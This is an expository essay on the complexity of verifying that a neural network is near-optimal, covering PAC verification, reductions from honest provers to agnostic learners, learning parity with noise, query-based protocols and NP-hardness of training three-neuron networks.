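# The hardness of finding a near-optimal neural network, and the burden it puts on an honest prover

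## A claim of near-optimality and the proof it calls for

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and training sets those weights so that the function's outputs match a collection of labelled examples. Training takes data and computing power that many users lack, so they get their networks from a company that has both. Suppose a buyer receives a network that sorts medical scans into healthy and diseased, tries it on some scans, and finds that it labels 15% of them wrongly. The buyer cannot tell from the error rate alone whether this is a good result. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) note in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, using the same figure, that 15% could be amazingly good compared with other models of the same kind, or very poor.

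Jonathan Shafer, who co-wrote that paper with three others, later illustrated the problem in his lecture slides, *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (2026). A seller asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80% accuracy on a validation set (examples held back from training), and the buyer has to decide whether to pay. Shafer suggests comparing the model with a benchmark, which in the theory that follows is the best model in a class that both sides have agreed on.

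The seller might simply claim that no network in the class is much better. Such a claim can be checked with an interactive proof, a protocol in which a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weaker verifier to convince it that a statement is true. Here the seller is the prover and the buyer is the verifier. With neural networks, most of the difficulty falls on the prover, even when the seller is honest.

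### Loss, classes and near-optimality

Let D be the probability distribution from which the data come, so that each draw gives an input x and its label y, which is 0 or 1. The loss of a model h is the probability that h labels a random draw wrongly:

L(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y].

A hypothesis class H is a set of models, and L(H) stands for the lowest loss that any member of H reaches (strictly, the infimum, since the members may approach a value that none of them attains). A model is near-optimal, or ε-good, when

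L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

With ε set at 2 percentage points, the buyer's network, which errs on 15% of scans, is near-optimal if the best network in the class errs on 14%, but far from near-optimal if the best one errs on 3%.

The simplest class that matters here is halfspaces. A halfspace computes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Geometrically, it divides the input space with a hyperplane and labels each input by which side it is on. It is also a neural network with a single threshold neuron. Larger networks arrange many neurons in layers, and the usual neuron today is the ReLU, which outputs max(0, w·x), where w is its weight vector and x its input. Fixing the number of layers and the number of neurons in each gives a class H with one member for every setting of the weights. For yes-or-no labels, a final threshold converts the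 network's output to 0 or 1.

Near-optimality is always relative to the class H. The best halfspace can have 15% loss on data where a two-layer network gets 2%, so the choice of H matters to a buyer who relies on the proof.

If some member of H fits the data perfectly, so that L(H) = 0, the problem is realizable. Agnostic learning drops that assumption. The labels may be noisy, or may follow a rule that no member of H can express, and the learner must still come within ε of the best member. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes an equivalent picture in which some member of H is the true rule and an adversary has corrupted the labels on a share L(H) of the data. Real data are almost never realizable for a class chosen in advance, so a buyer would normally face the agnostic case.

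A proper learner must output a member of H, while an improper learner may output any model whose loss is within ε of L(H), as long as the model is not too slow to run.

### Polynomial time and NP-hardness

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of its input. For an input of size 100, a cubic algorithm takes about a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps on inputs of size n needs about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to finish in practice. Theorists therefore use "efficient" to mean polynomial time. NP is the family of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution, whether or not one can find it. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for everything in NP. Proofs of NP-hardness usually start from 3-SAT, which asks whether some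 assignment of true and false satisfies a formula made of three-variable clauses. The conjecture P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved, is that no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm. In October 2026, an algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs fully exponential time. It did not refute P ≠ NP, because the running time that Lance Fortnow gives in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) still grows faster than any polynomial.

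Any proof that learning is hard has to assume some such conjecture. Servedio points out that if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find a model consistent with the data in any reasonable class that contains one, so learning in the realizable case would be efficient.

A small example from the same survey shows how NP-hardness enters learning and why the distinction between proper and improper learners matters. The class to be learned consists of formulas that are an OR of three ANDs over n true-or-false variables. Any graph with n vertices can be turned into a set of examples for this class. Each vertex gives a positive example, a string of n ones with a zero at that vertex's position. Each edge gives a negative example, with zeros at the positions of its two endpoints. Some formula in the class fits all these examples if and only if the graph can be coloured with three colours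 so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Deciding whether such a colouring exists is NP-hard, so a proper learner for the class cannot be efficient (assuming that randomized algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems efficiently either). An improper learner can be efficient, because every OR of three ANDs can be rewritten as an AND of three-variable ORs, and a simple elimination algorithm learns formulas of that shape in polynomial time. The problem is therefore hard only when the learner must output an OR of three ANDs. Each hardness result for neural networks has to be checked to see whether it likewise depends on the form of the output or also rules out improper learners.

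### PAC verification

Goldwasser and colleagues formalized the buyer's problem as PAC verification in a 2021 conference paper. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard model of learning from random examples. The verifier and the prover each have their own access to the data, which in the simplest case means independent random draws from D. They exchange messages, and then the verifier either outputs a model or rejects. A class H is PAC verifiable if there is a verifier V and an honest prover P such that, for every accuracy ε, every failure probability δ and every distribution D in the family under consideration, two conditions hold.

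Completeness means that when V interacts with P, the probability is at least 1 − δ that V does not reject and outputs an h with L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

Soundness means that when V interacts with any other prover, including one with unlimited computing power, the probability that V outputs an h with L(h) > L(H) + ε is at most δ.

Soundness alone is trivial, since a verifier that always rejects never accepts a bad model. Completeness rules out this verifier. It is also the only condition that constrains the honest prover, who must succeed on every distribution in the family, including the difficult ones.

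The paper also allows a looser version, in which the output need only satisfy L(h) ≤ α·L(H) + ε. If the best network has 10% loss and α is 2, a network with 20% loss passes. The strict version has α = 1. Verification is proper if V never outputs a model outside H.

The third requirement, which Goldwasser and colleagues "insist on", is double efficiency. The running time and the number of samples must be polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the parameters that measure the size of the class, for both the verifier and the honest prover. Classical interactive proofs often put no limit on the honest prover's computation, which is fine for studying what can be proved in principle but useless when somebody has to play the prover. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) design interactive proofs for checking the work of AI models, with a polynomial-time prover and a verifier that needs even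 less computation. They motivate earlier work with bounded provers by noting that an AI model in the prover's role may be powerful but has limited computing power, and the same reason applies here.

Not every paper on PAC verification keeps to this. In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) study how few samples the verifier needs. They give the honest prover a full description of D, and their general protocol begins with the prover computing and sending an approximately optimal member of H. They do not try to bound how much computation this takes, though they suspect that their concrete applications have doubly efficient versions. That is reasonable for their question, but if the prover has to train a neural network, this first step may account for most of the difficulty.

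The same paper distinguishes three settings by the input distributions D for which completeness and soundness must hold. In distribution-free verification, both must hold for every D. In distribution-specific verification, both need to hold only when the inputs follow one known distribution, such as a Gaussian. In testable verification, soundness must hold for every D, but the honest prover needs to succeed only when the inputs follow the known distribution. This makes the honest prover's task easier than in the distribution-free setting without weakening the protection against a dishonest one.

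### What the buyer can measure alone

The left side of L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε is cheap to estimate. The buyer collects m fresh examples after receiving the network, runs the network on them, and counts the errors. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far such an average strays from the true value: the probability that the measured loss differs from L(h) by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2mt²). Solving for m gives

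m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

For a margin of one percentage point and 99% confidence, this comes to about 26,500 examples. Raising the confidence to 99.99% takes about 49,500, and halving the margin quadruples the number. The formula doesn't depend on the network's size, so a network with a trillion weights needs no more test examples than a halfspace does. The examples must be fresh, because if the seller could train on them, the measured loss would no longer be an unbiased estimate of the true loss.

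In the realizable case, the verifier only needs to test the network on examples. Since L(H) = 0, "near-optimal" means "loss at most ε", and Goldwasser and colleagues give the obvious test, which accepts if the network errs on at most a 0.9ε fraction of the examples. With ε at 5%, about 60,000 examples are enough for the test to accept a network with loss of 4% or less, and to reject one with loss above 5%, with probability at least 9/10 in each case. The test still works if L(H) is only known to be at most ε/2.

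The verifier needs far fewer examples if it accepts only a model that makes no errors on them. In Servedio's argument for checking a guess against a true rule, a model with loss above ε passes m random examples without an error with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. For ε = 5%, this bound drops below 1% at 90 examples. But the test would often reject an honest prover, because a network with 1% loss, well within the 5% allowed, would make at least one error in 90 examples about 60% of the time.

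Learning, by contrast, needs more examples as the VC dimension d of the class H grows. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that members of H can label in every possible way, which is n + 1 for halfspaces on n-dimensional inputs. In the realizable case, learning takes at least on the order of d/ε examples. If d is one million and ε is 5%, that is 20 million, up to a constant factor, compared with the verifier's 60,000. The gap grows without limit as d increases.

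### The term nobody can read off

In the agnostic case the right side of the inequality contains L(H), and no test of the network in hand reveals its value. The claim is equivalent to L(H) ≥ L(h) − ε, which is a lower bound on the loss of every network in the class. A rival network with 3% loss would refute the seller's claim for the 15% network, but even a thousand failed attempts to find such a rival would not prove the claim, since the next attempt might succeed.

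The buyer could try to estimate L(H) directly. With on the order of d/ε² examples, the measured losses of all members of H are simultaneously close to their true losses, so the lowest measured loss is a good estimate of L(H). For d of one million and ε of 2%, that means 2.5 billion examples, again up to a constant. The buyer would then have to repeat all of the seller's work by finding the member with the lowest loss on that sample, a task called empirical risk minimization.

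A prover can reduce the number of examples the verifier needs, but *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) proves that this number is always at least on the order of √d. Take d equally likely inputs that H can label in every possible way. In one world, a fresh coin flip decides the label at every draw, so every network has a loss of one half. In a second world, coin flips fixed each input's label in advance, so some network in H has zero loss. Until the verifier draws the same input twice, its examples look the same in both worlds, and a lying prover in the second world can behave just as the honest prover would in the first. By the birthday paradox, repeats start to appear after roughly √d draws, or about a thousand when d is one million. For some simple classes, such as unions of intervals on a line, the same paper gives protocols in which the verifier needs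 only about this many examples. The bound applies only to the number of examples, not to how long the honest prover has to compute.

### A faithful training run can still fail

The buyer might try to avoid the comparison with L(H) by checking how the seller trained the network. Cryptographic protocols for delegating computation let a seller prove that it ran a given program on a given input and reported the true output. The buyer could specify the training program and ask for such a proof.

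Goldwasser and colleagues explain why this does not answer the buyer's question. A delegation protocol takes the input as fixed and known, so it cannot detect whether the company trained on skewed or low-quality data. Even with flawless data and a flawless run, the network can be bad. Training usually proceeds by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss on the training data. Training can get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, although much better settings exist elsewhere. Goldwasser and colleagues write that the verifier should reject such a network "despite being the outcome of a correct computation".

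That is right for the buyer, who is paying for a good network, but it means that an honest seller can fail. "Honest" here means following the protocol. If the protocol tells the prover to run gradient descent and send the result, then an honest prover whose run gets stuck will fail, and the protocol is not complete. To restore completeness, the protocol's designer must supply a training method that reaches a near-optimal network, with high probability, on every distribution covered. Mutreja and Shafer concede that many algorithms used in practice do not reach this goal, or at least not provably, and instead reach some loss that is typically good enough.

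So the honest prover has two burdens. It must find a network in H, or an improper substitute, with loss within ε of L(H). This is already a learning problem, and since the exchange produces a good model, an efficient prover and verifier together amount to an efficient learner. The prover must also convince the verifier that nothing in H is much better, for instance with what Goldwasser and colleagues call a certificate of loss, a short string from which the verifier can confirm a lower bound on L(H). In the realizable case, the prover only has to find the network, because no loss is below zero.

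## Why an efficient honest prover is also an efficient learner

If both parties in a PAC verification protocol for a class H run in polynomial time, a single program M can simulate them both. M draws each party's examples, flips each party's coins, and runs the two algorithms in turn, passing each message from one to the other. M outputs the verifier's model or, if the verifier rejects, some fixed model, such as the one that labels every input 0.

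M is an agnostic learner for H because, by completeness, with probability at least 1 − δ over the examples and coins of both parties, the verifier does not reject and its model has loss at most L(H) + ε. If the prover uses m_P examples and T_P steps, and the verifier uses m_V examples and T_V steps, then M uses m_P + m_V examples and T_P + T_V steps, plus the time to copy messages, which is at most the time the parties took to write them. These totals are polynomial because each term is, so M is efficient.

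So if no polynomial-time algorithm agnostically learns H, no doubly efficient protocol verifies it. More generally, if learning H takes T steps, the two parties together need about T steps, and when the verifier does little work, the honest prover must do nearly all of them. The argument doesn't use soundness, so the barrier would remain even if the buyer trusted the seller completely and only wanted a near-optimal network.

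A protocol with a fixed failure probability still yields a reliable learner. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) states several protocols for a failure probability of one in ten. If M runs five times on fresh data, the chance that all five models are bad is 1 in 100,000, and M can keep the model with the lowest loss on a further batch of examples. With ε at 2%, about 69,000 examples are enough to measure all five losses to within one percentage point, again with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure. The loss of the model M keeps is then within 2ε of L(H).

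The converse is trivial, because if H has an efficient agnostic learner, the verifier can run it and ignore the prover. So when both parties have the same kind of data, an efficient honest prover can save the verifier examples or work, but it cannot make a new class efficiently learnable. Goldwasser and colleagues give a protocol in which a verifier with many unlabelled inputs but few labels asks the prover for the missing labels. The verifier needs far fewer labels of its own, but the protocol runs in polynomial time only if some efficient algorithm performs empirical risk minimization for H.

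### Where the argument can fail to apply

M succeeds only on the distributions for which the protocol is complete, so a hardness proof has to draw its hard data from those distributions. A proof that uses a contrived finite set of points doesn't apply to a protocol that is complete only for Gaussian inputs. Completeness restricted in this way is one of the weaker claims that an honest prover may be able to meet efficiently.

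If the protocol allows a multiplicative slack α, M guarantees only a loss of at most α·L(H) + ε. The values of α that a hardness result rules out then depend on the gap between the best possible loss and the loss that is hard to achieve. If it is hard to find a model with 11% loss when the best one has 10%, there is no efficient honest prover with α = 1 and small ε, but there could be one with α = 2. If it is hard to find a model with 49% loss when the best one has 1%, every slack up to about 48 is ruled out. In the realizable case, slack makes no difference because L(H) is zero.

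M outputs whatever the verifier outputs. If the verifier may output only members of H, M is a proper learner, and NP-hardness of proper learning is enough to rule out the protocol. If the verifier may output a hypothesis outside H, ruling out the protocol requires hardness for improper learners. For example, NP-hardness rules out a protocol that must output a formula made of three ANDs, as in the previous section, but not a protocol that may output the rewritten form.

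The prover in the definition starts with only ε, δ and its access to the data. A seller that generated the data from a network it chose already has that network as an answer, and M does not. In an earlier proof model for testing properties of distributions, which Goldwasser and colleagues attribute to Chiesa and Gur, the honest prover may know the whole distribution. M could not in general reconstruct the distribution from a polynomial number of examples, so merging the two parties in such a model would not give an ordinary learner. The argument also does not apply when the honest prover may compute without limit, and Gur and colleagues have a protocol for every class in that setting.

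The remaining premise is that the prover and the learner see the same data. M needs everything that either party has. If the prover can make membership queries (ask for the label of any input it chooses), then M is a learner with membership queries. A proof that random examples are not enough does not rule out such a learner.

### Parities with noise

A parity on n-bit strings has a secret set of positions and outputs 1 if the input has an odd number of ones in those positions. We can write the secret as an n-bit string a, so the output on input x is a·x modulo 2. The secret is easy to find from noiseless random examples, because each example is a linear equation in the bits of a, and Gaussian elimination solves the system once it has slightly more than n equations.

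If each label is flipped independently with probability η, elimination runs into trouble because adding equations also adds their errors. A sum of k equations is correct with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2η)ᵏ/2. For 10% noise and k = 50, this is about 0.500007, which is too close to chance to be useful. The assumption that no efficient algorithm solves this problem from random examples is called learning parity with noise, or LPN. In *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning*, Feldman (2009) noted that the best algorithm then known takes about 2 to the power n/log n steps, and that the problem is equivalent to decoding random linear codes, an old open problem in coding theory, and to agnostic learning of parities under uniformly distributed inputs.

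LPN is relevant to neural networks because a two-layer network with n threshold neurons can compute any parity on n bits. The kth hidden neuron fires when at least k of the secret positions hold a one, and the output neuron adds up the firing neurons with alternating signs. If the labels follow a parity with 10% noise, some network of this shape has 10% loss. If M finds a model h, of any form, with at most 12% loss, then h differs from the noiseless parity on at most 2.5% of inputs. M can evaluate h on any input, so it takes random inputs x, flips bit i, and checks whether the output of h changes. At least 95% of the time, the output changes exactly when position i is one of the secret positions, so M can recover each bit of a by majority vote.

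So if LPN is hard, two-layer networks of width n have no doubly efficient protocol in which both parties see only random examples. This remains true if improper outputs are allowed or if completeness is required only for uniform inputs.

### The interactive Goldreich-Levin protocol

With membership queries, the same bit-flipping trick works on the data itself. If the labels disagree with a parity on less than a quarter of all inputs, then the labels of x and of x with bit i flipped are both right more than half the time, so a majority vote over random x shows whether the parity depends on bit i. Above a quarter, the vote can fail. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm, a 1989 result from cryptography, works for any disagreement below one half, and Goldwasser and colleagues turned it into an interactive proof.

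In this setting, the inputs are uniform strings of n bits, labeled by a fixed but arbitrary function f. The verifier gets random examples, while the prover can query f. The coefficient of a parity is the share of inputs on which it agrees with f minus the share on which it disagrees, so the parity's loss is (1 − coefficient)/2. The squares of all 2ⁿ coefficients sum to 1, so at most 1/τ² parities are heavy, meaning that their coefficients have absolute value at least τ. The verifier's goal is to obtain a list that contains all the heavy parities.

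1. The verifier draws m random examples, where m is log₂(40n/τ⁴ + 1) rounded up, and secretly picks a position i\*. It flips bit i\* in each of its m inputs and forms the set W of all strings that it can make by XORing the altered inputs together. It sends the prover a random basis of W, that is, a minimal set of strings whose XORs make up W.
2. The prover takes every string in W, flips each of its n positions in turn, queries f on all the results and sends back the labels.
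3. Flipping bit i\* a second time restores the verifier's original inputs, so the prover has just labelled m points whose labels the verifier already knows. The verifier compares them and rejects if any label differs.
4. The verifier tries every way of assigning a bit to each basis string, as a guess at the value of a heavy parity there. A guess fixes the parity's value on all of W, because parities are linear. For each position i, the verifier XORs the guessed value at x with the prover's label for x with bit i flipped, and takes the majority over the nonzero x in W. The n majority bits spell out a parity, which goes on the list together with its complement.

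Guessing replaces one of the two noisy labels in the simple trick with a value that is exactly right for one of the guesses. With that guess, the vote is correct wherever f agrees with the parity at a single point, which happens on at least a 1/2 + τ/2 fraction of inputs. There are only polynomially many guesses because m is logarithmic. An honest round puts every heavy parity on the list with probability at least one half.

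A lying prover cannot tell which points the verifier knows. If it lies on less than a τ/4 share of the points at every position, the lies take up less than half of the margin τ/2, so the majorities remain correct. Otherwise, it lies on at least a τ/4 share at some position i. The verifier picks i\* = i with probability 1/n, and then detects a lie at one of its known points with probability at least τ/4. Each such round catches the prover with probability at least τ/(4n), so (4n/τ + 1)·log(1/δ) rounds reduce the verifier's chance of being fooled to δ.

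For n = 100, τ = 0.1 and δ = 1%, a round uses 26 examples, and the protocol needs about 27,000 rounds (with logarithms to base 2). The verifier draws about 690,000 random examples. The prover makes about 180 trillion queries, and the verifier has to process all the answers. The work is polynomial, but the protocol doesn't save the verifier any computation. It lets the verifier benefit from queries without having to make them or trust the answers. The honest prover only looks up labels, while the verifier does all the learning.

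The verifier turns the list into a model by using its own random examples to estimate the coefficient of each listed parity, then outputting the weighted sum of the parities. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that when τ is ε/(4t), the squared loss of this sum is close to the best achievable by any function with at most t nonzero coefficients. The list may contain more than t parities, so the output can fall outside this class, which makes the verification improper. This doesn't contradict the argument about M, because M here is a learner with membership queries and LPN concerns learners that have only random examples.

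### Fewer examples and larger classes

The number of examples in this protocol grows with the input length n. Gur and colleagues remove that dependence by letting the prover find the heavy parities while the verifier only checks that none is missing. The verifier draws s random strings and sorts all 2ⁿ parities into 2ˢ buckets by their values on these strings. Two parities share a bucket with probability 2⁻ˢ, so a small s that does not depend on n is enough to separate the heavy ones.

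The verifier then estimates the largest coefficient in each bucket without knowing which parity it belongs to. With labels written as +1 and −1, the sum of the fourth powers of the coefficients in a bucket equals the average of

± f(x)·f(y)·f(z)·f(x ⊕ y ⊕ z ⊕ w),

where x, y and z are uniform, w is a random XOR of some of the s strings, and the bucket and w determine the sign. Fourth powers keep a crowd of small coefficients from looking like a large one. In a bucket with 2,500 coefficients of 0.01, the square root of the sum of squares is 0.5, while the fourth root of the sum of fourth powers is 0.07. If a bucket shows a large coefficient and the prover has named no parity in it, the verifier rejects.

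This check needs queries, which the prover again answers. Each of the four points is uniform on its own, so the verifier can put one of its own random examples at a random place among its q queries and generate the others around it. If one answer in a batch is false, the verifier misses it with probability 1 − 1/q, and Gur and colleagues show that 200·q·ln(1/δ) random examples, one per batch, make the protocol sound. The method applies to any protocol whose queries the verifier can fix in advance, as long as each query follows the same distribution as the random examples and the verifier can build a batch around a given point. For the best-fitting parity, up to a constant error, the verifier needs a constant number of examples regardless of the input length n. Its running time still grows with n because it has to read and write the strings.

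The same paper gives a protocol for verifying circuits of constant depth and polynomial size with AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates. The protocol builds on a query-based agnostic learner from *Agnostic Learning from Tolerant Natural Proofs*, by Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues. They built the learner from an efficient test that separates functions close to simple circuits from random functions. Gur and colleagues point out that a query-free version of this learner would solve LPN in quasi-polynomial time, meaning 2^((log n)^c) for some constant c. A query-free version for circuits with other modular gates would do the same for Learning with Errors, which is the analogous problem with noisy equations modulo a larger number and is the basis of lattice cryptography.

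However, the result gives a buyer a very weak guarantee. Both parties take quasi-polynomial time, the output is improper, and the slack is on the order of (log n)¹⁶ᶜ⁺⁸ for circuits of depth c. For depth 2 and a million input bits, the slack is about 10⁵², ignoring constants, so the guarantee is empty unless the best circuit errs on fewer than one input in 10⁵².

The result is better for k-juntas, which are functions that depend on only k of their n input bits. The verifier uses 2ᵏ·poly(k/ε) random examples, a number independent of n, and there is no multiplicative slack. The protocol uses an algorithm that estimates L(H) for juntas from a limited number of queries. The prover sends a junta, and the verifier measures its loss and accepts if the result is close enough to the estimate of L(H). The prover therefore doesn't have to show that no other junta is better, but it still has to find a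 good one, so Gur and colleagues call their prover "essentially as efficient as any k-junta learning algorithm that it invokes".

How efficient the prover can be depends on its data. According to *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2025), learners with queries take poly(n)·2^O(k) steps when inputs are uniform, while learners with random examples need about n to a power proportional to k steps, if parities on few positions are hard to learn with noise. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of positions. A prover without queries may have enough examples to identify the right set but not enough time to find it.

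### When queries help an agnostic learner

All these protocols assume that the inputs are uniform. Feldman proved that without some such restriction, queries do not help an agnostic learner, which settled a conjecture from 1994. Suppose an algorithm A uses queries to learn H agnostically on every distribution. A learner without queries can simulate A by first drawing a sample of random examples, large enough that measured losses are close to true ones. If the same input occurs with both labels, the learner cancels the two examples, since every model gets exactly one of them right. It then runs A on the uniform distribution over the remaining examples. When A queries an input, the learner answers with the recorded label if the input is among them and with 1 otherwise.

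These invented answers don't affect any model's loss, because inputs outside the sample have probability zero under the distribution A now runs on. A's guarantee covers this distribution too, so A must find a model with nearly the lowest loss on the sample, and that model is near-optimal on the original data. The procedure makes no real queries and requires only running A with ε/2 and δ/2 and processing about (d·log(d/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, where d is the VC dimension of H together with the models that A can output. Feldman notes that the proof also works with multiplicative slack.

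In a distribution-free protocol, an efficient honest prover gives an efficient learner without queries, even if the prover itself uses them. Merging the prover and verifier gives a learner with queries, and Feldman's reduction removes the queries. The reduction requires a learner that works on the uniform distribution over a small sample. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the interactive Goldreich-Levin protocol, which is complete only when inputs are uniform over the whole domain.

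Queries do help under uniform inputs. Feldman proved this assuming only that one-way functions exist, which is a weaker assumption than LPN. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. In simplified form, his functions take a pair (z, x) and output the XOR of two bits, a pseudorandom function of z and a secret parity of x. Random examples almost never repeat a z, so their labels look random. A learner with queries can hold z fixed, vary x and recover the parity with the Goldreich-Levin algorithm.

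Testable verification requires completeness only on a known input distribution. Lange and Qiao's theorem shows that this relaxation does not preserve the benefit of queries for spread-out distributions such as the uniform one. The theorem concerns testable learners, which may reject the data but must never output a bad model. If a testable learner runs in time t with queries, then some learner runs in time polynomial in t on the known distribution with random examples alone.

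The proof uses coin flips to answer the learner's queries and passes on only the examples whose labels match the flips. If the original labels were random, the remaining inputs still look uniform, so the learner must output a model, and that model is no better than guessing. If a member of H produced the labels, the learner must either reject or output an accurate model. The learner's behaviour therefore distinguishes labels produced by a member of H from random ones, and an earlier reduction turns any such test into an agnostic learner.

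Running both parties of a testable protocol as one algorithm gives such a testable learner, since soundness also holds against the honest prover. So if LPN is hard, parities have no doubly efficient testable protocol, even when the prover can make queries. The buyer in the Goldreich-Levin protocol must know in advance that the inputs are uniform.

The queries also have to go far from the random examples. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) proves that under uniform inputs, queries that differ from some random example in at most a constant number of bits do not help agnostic learning. Such queries are enough to learn parities with independent random noise, by the bit-flipping trick, but not with arbitrary disagreement. This limits a seller in practice, because a radiologist can label a slightly altered scan, but a string of random pixels has no meaningful label. Unrestricted queries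 are realistic mainly when a program supplies the labels, for instance when a small network has to imitate a large one that the seller owns.

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023) found in *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* that queries substantially speed up learning for halfspaces and neural networks with Gaussian inputs. Their algorithm uses queries to estimate gradients of a smoothed version of the label function. It uses these gradients to find the few directions in input space that matter, then fits a polynomial in those directions. For a single halfspace or ReLU it takes poly(n)·2^poly(1/ε) steps, whereas learners with random examples need n^poly(1/ε) under standard cryptographic assumptions. If both exponents were 1/ε², then with n = 1,000 and ε = 0.2 the exponential factor with queries would be 2²⁵, or about 34 million, while learners with random examples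 would need 1,000²⁵, or 10⁷⁵, steps.

The running time is still exponential in 1/ε, so a prover that runs this algorithm is not efficient in the sense that Goldwasser and colleagues require. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that proper learners cannot avoid this exponential dependence even with queries. For ReLU networks of depth ℓ and width S, the time is poly(n)·2^poly(ℓS/ε), which is practical only for very small networks. A query learner also yields a protocol only if the verifier can check the answers, for example by hiding known examples among the queries.

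If one-way functions exist, even queries do not let the prover learn all large networks efficiently. Gur and colleagues cite a 1986 result that, under this assumption, no efficient algorithm learns all polynomial-size circuits, even with membership queries, uniform inputs and a circuit in the class that fits perfectly. A neural network can simulate such a circuit with one neuron per gate, so polynomial-size networks are at least as hard to learn. The verifier's test is efficient in this realizable case, but the honest prover would have no efficient way to find a network that passes it.

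## NP-hardness of training small networks

The networks in that last result are large enough to simulate any polynomial-size circuit. Much smaller networks are hard to train when the prover must output a network of a fixed shape. Training is NP-hard with three neurons, or with just one if the labels are noisy. The proofs treat training as exact minimization, which means finding the weights with the lowest loss on a fixed sample of m labelled examples.

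A fixed sample of m examples defines a distribution in which each example has probability 1/m. Suppose a doubly efficient protocol works for every distribution and its verifier outputs only networks in H. Anyone with a sample could then run both the prover and the verifier on random draws from it, with ε set to 1/(2m). A classifier's loss on the sample is a multiple of 1/m, so a network whose loss is within 1/(2m) of the minimum achieves the minimum. The running time is polynomial in 1/ε and therefore in m. So if exact minimization over H is NP-hard, no such protocol exists unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-hard problems efficiently.

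### Three threshold neurons

Judd (1988), in *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning*, proved that deciding whether a given network can fit a given sample is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP). The networks in the proof have irregular connections, and the number of hidden neurons, those between the inputs and the output, grows with the number of inputs. The proof therefore left open whether simple networks are easy to train. Megiddo (1988), in *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether two hyperplanes can be placed so that every point of one set, and no point of another, lies on a chosen side of each. Such a pair of hyperplanes corresponds to a network with two hidden threshold neurons and an output neuron that computes AND.

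In 1989, Blum and Rivest proved the same in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* for the full three-neuron network, whose output neuron can be any threshold neuron. Their proof uses only inputs of zeros and ones, a restriction under which Megiddo's proof does not work.

The reduction starts from set splitting, an NP-complete problem. Given a finite set and a list of subsets, the problem is to decide whether one can divide the elements into two parts so that no subset lies entirely inside one part. Each element becomes an input of the network. The sample contains the origin with a positive label, one negative point per element, with a one at that element's position, and one positive point per subset, with ones at the positions of its members. For the elements 1, 2 and 3 and the subsets {1,2} and {2,3}, the negative points are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and the positive points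 are (0,0,0), (1,1,0) and (0,1,1).

Putting 1 and 3 in one part and 2 in the other splits both subsets. Each part gives a halfspace, with weight −1 on the elements in the part and weight n (here 3) on the others. The halfspace contains the points whose weighted sum is above −1/2.

| Point | Label | Sum for part {1,3}: −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ | Sum for part {2}: 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ | Both accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
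| 000 | + | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 100 | − | −1 | 3 | no |
| 010 | − | 3 | −1 | no |
| 001 | − | −1 | 3 | no |
| 110 | + | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 011 | + | 2 | 2 | yes |

The AND of the two halfspaces labels every point correctly. This works for any valid split because, for each part, every subset has a member outside it, and that member's weight of n outweighs the combined weight of the at most n − 1 members inside.

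Conversely, two halfspaces whose AND fits the sample give a valid split, in which each element is assigned to a halfspace that rejects its point. Both halfspaces accept the origin, where the sum is 0, so their thresholds are negative. If a halfspace with threshold t rejected both 100 and 010, the sum at each would be at most t, and the sum at 110 would be at most 2t, which is below t. The halfspace would also reject 110, which has a positive label. So elements 1 and 2 cannot be in the same part, and the same argument works for subsets of any size. If we add the subset {1,3}, no split exists, since two of the three elements always share a part. The extra positive point 101 therefore makes the sample impossible to fit with an AND of two halfspaces.

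Blum and Rivest ensure that the output neuron computes AND by adding three inputs, set to zero in all the earlier examples, and six new examples. On the new inputs, these examples are 101 and 011 (positive) and 100, 010, 001 and 111 (negative), with zeros elsewhere. The origin is also a positive example, and each pair of these three positive points has the same midpoint as some pair of negative points. So any halfspace that contains two of the positive points also contains a negative one. This rules out a single halfspace, and also an OR of two, since one of them would have to contain at least two of the positive points. An AND still works if the first halfspace has weights 1, 1, −1 on the new inputs and the second has −1, −1, 1.

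An algorithm that found a perfect network whenever one exists could be used to decide set splitting, by running it and checking whether its output fits the training data. The hardness therefore holds in the realizable case, where a perfect network exists and the verifier only has to test it.

But this proof only covers a perfect fit. With 100 elements and 300 subsets, the sample has 407 points, so a network that gets one of them wrong has a loss of 0.25%, which a buyer with ε at 2% would accept. Later work showed that approximate fits can be hard to find too. According to Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket (2017), in *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds*, Khot and Saket proved that even when an AND of two halfspaces fits the data perfectly, it is hard to find an AND of any constant number of halfspaces that does noticeably better than guessing.

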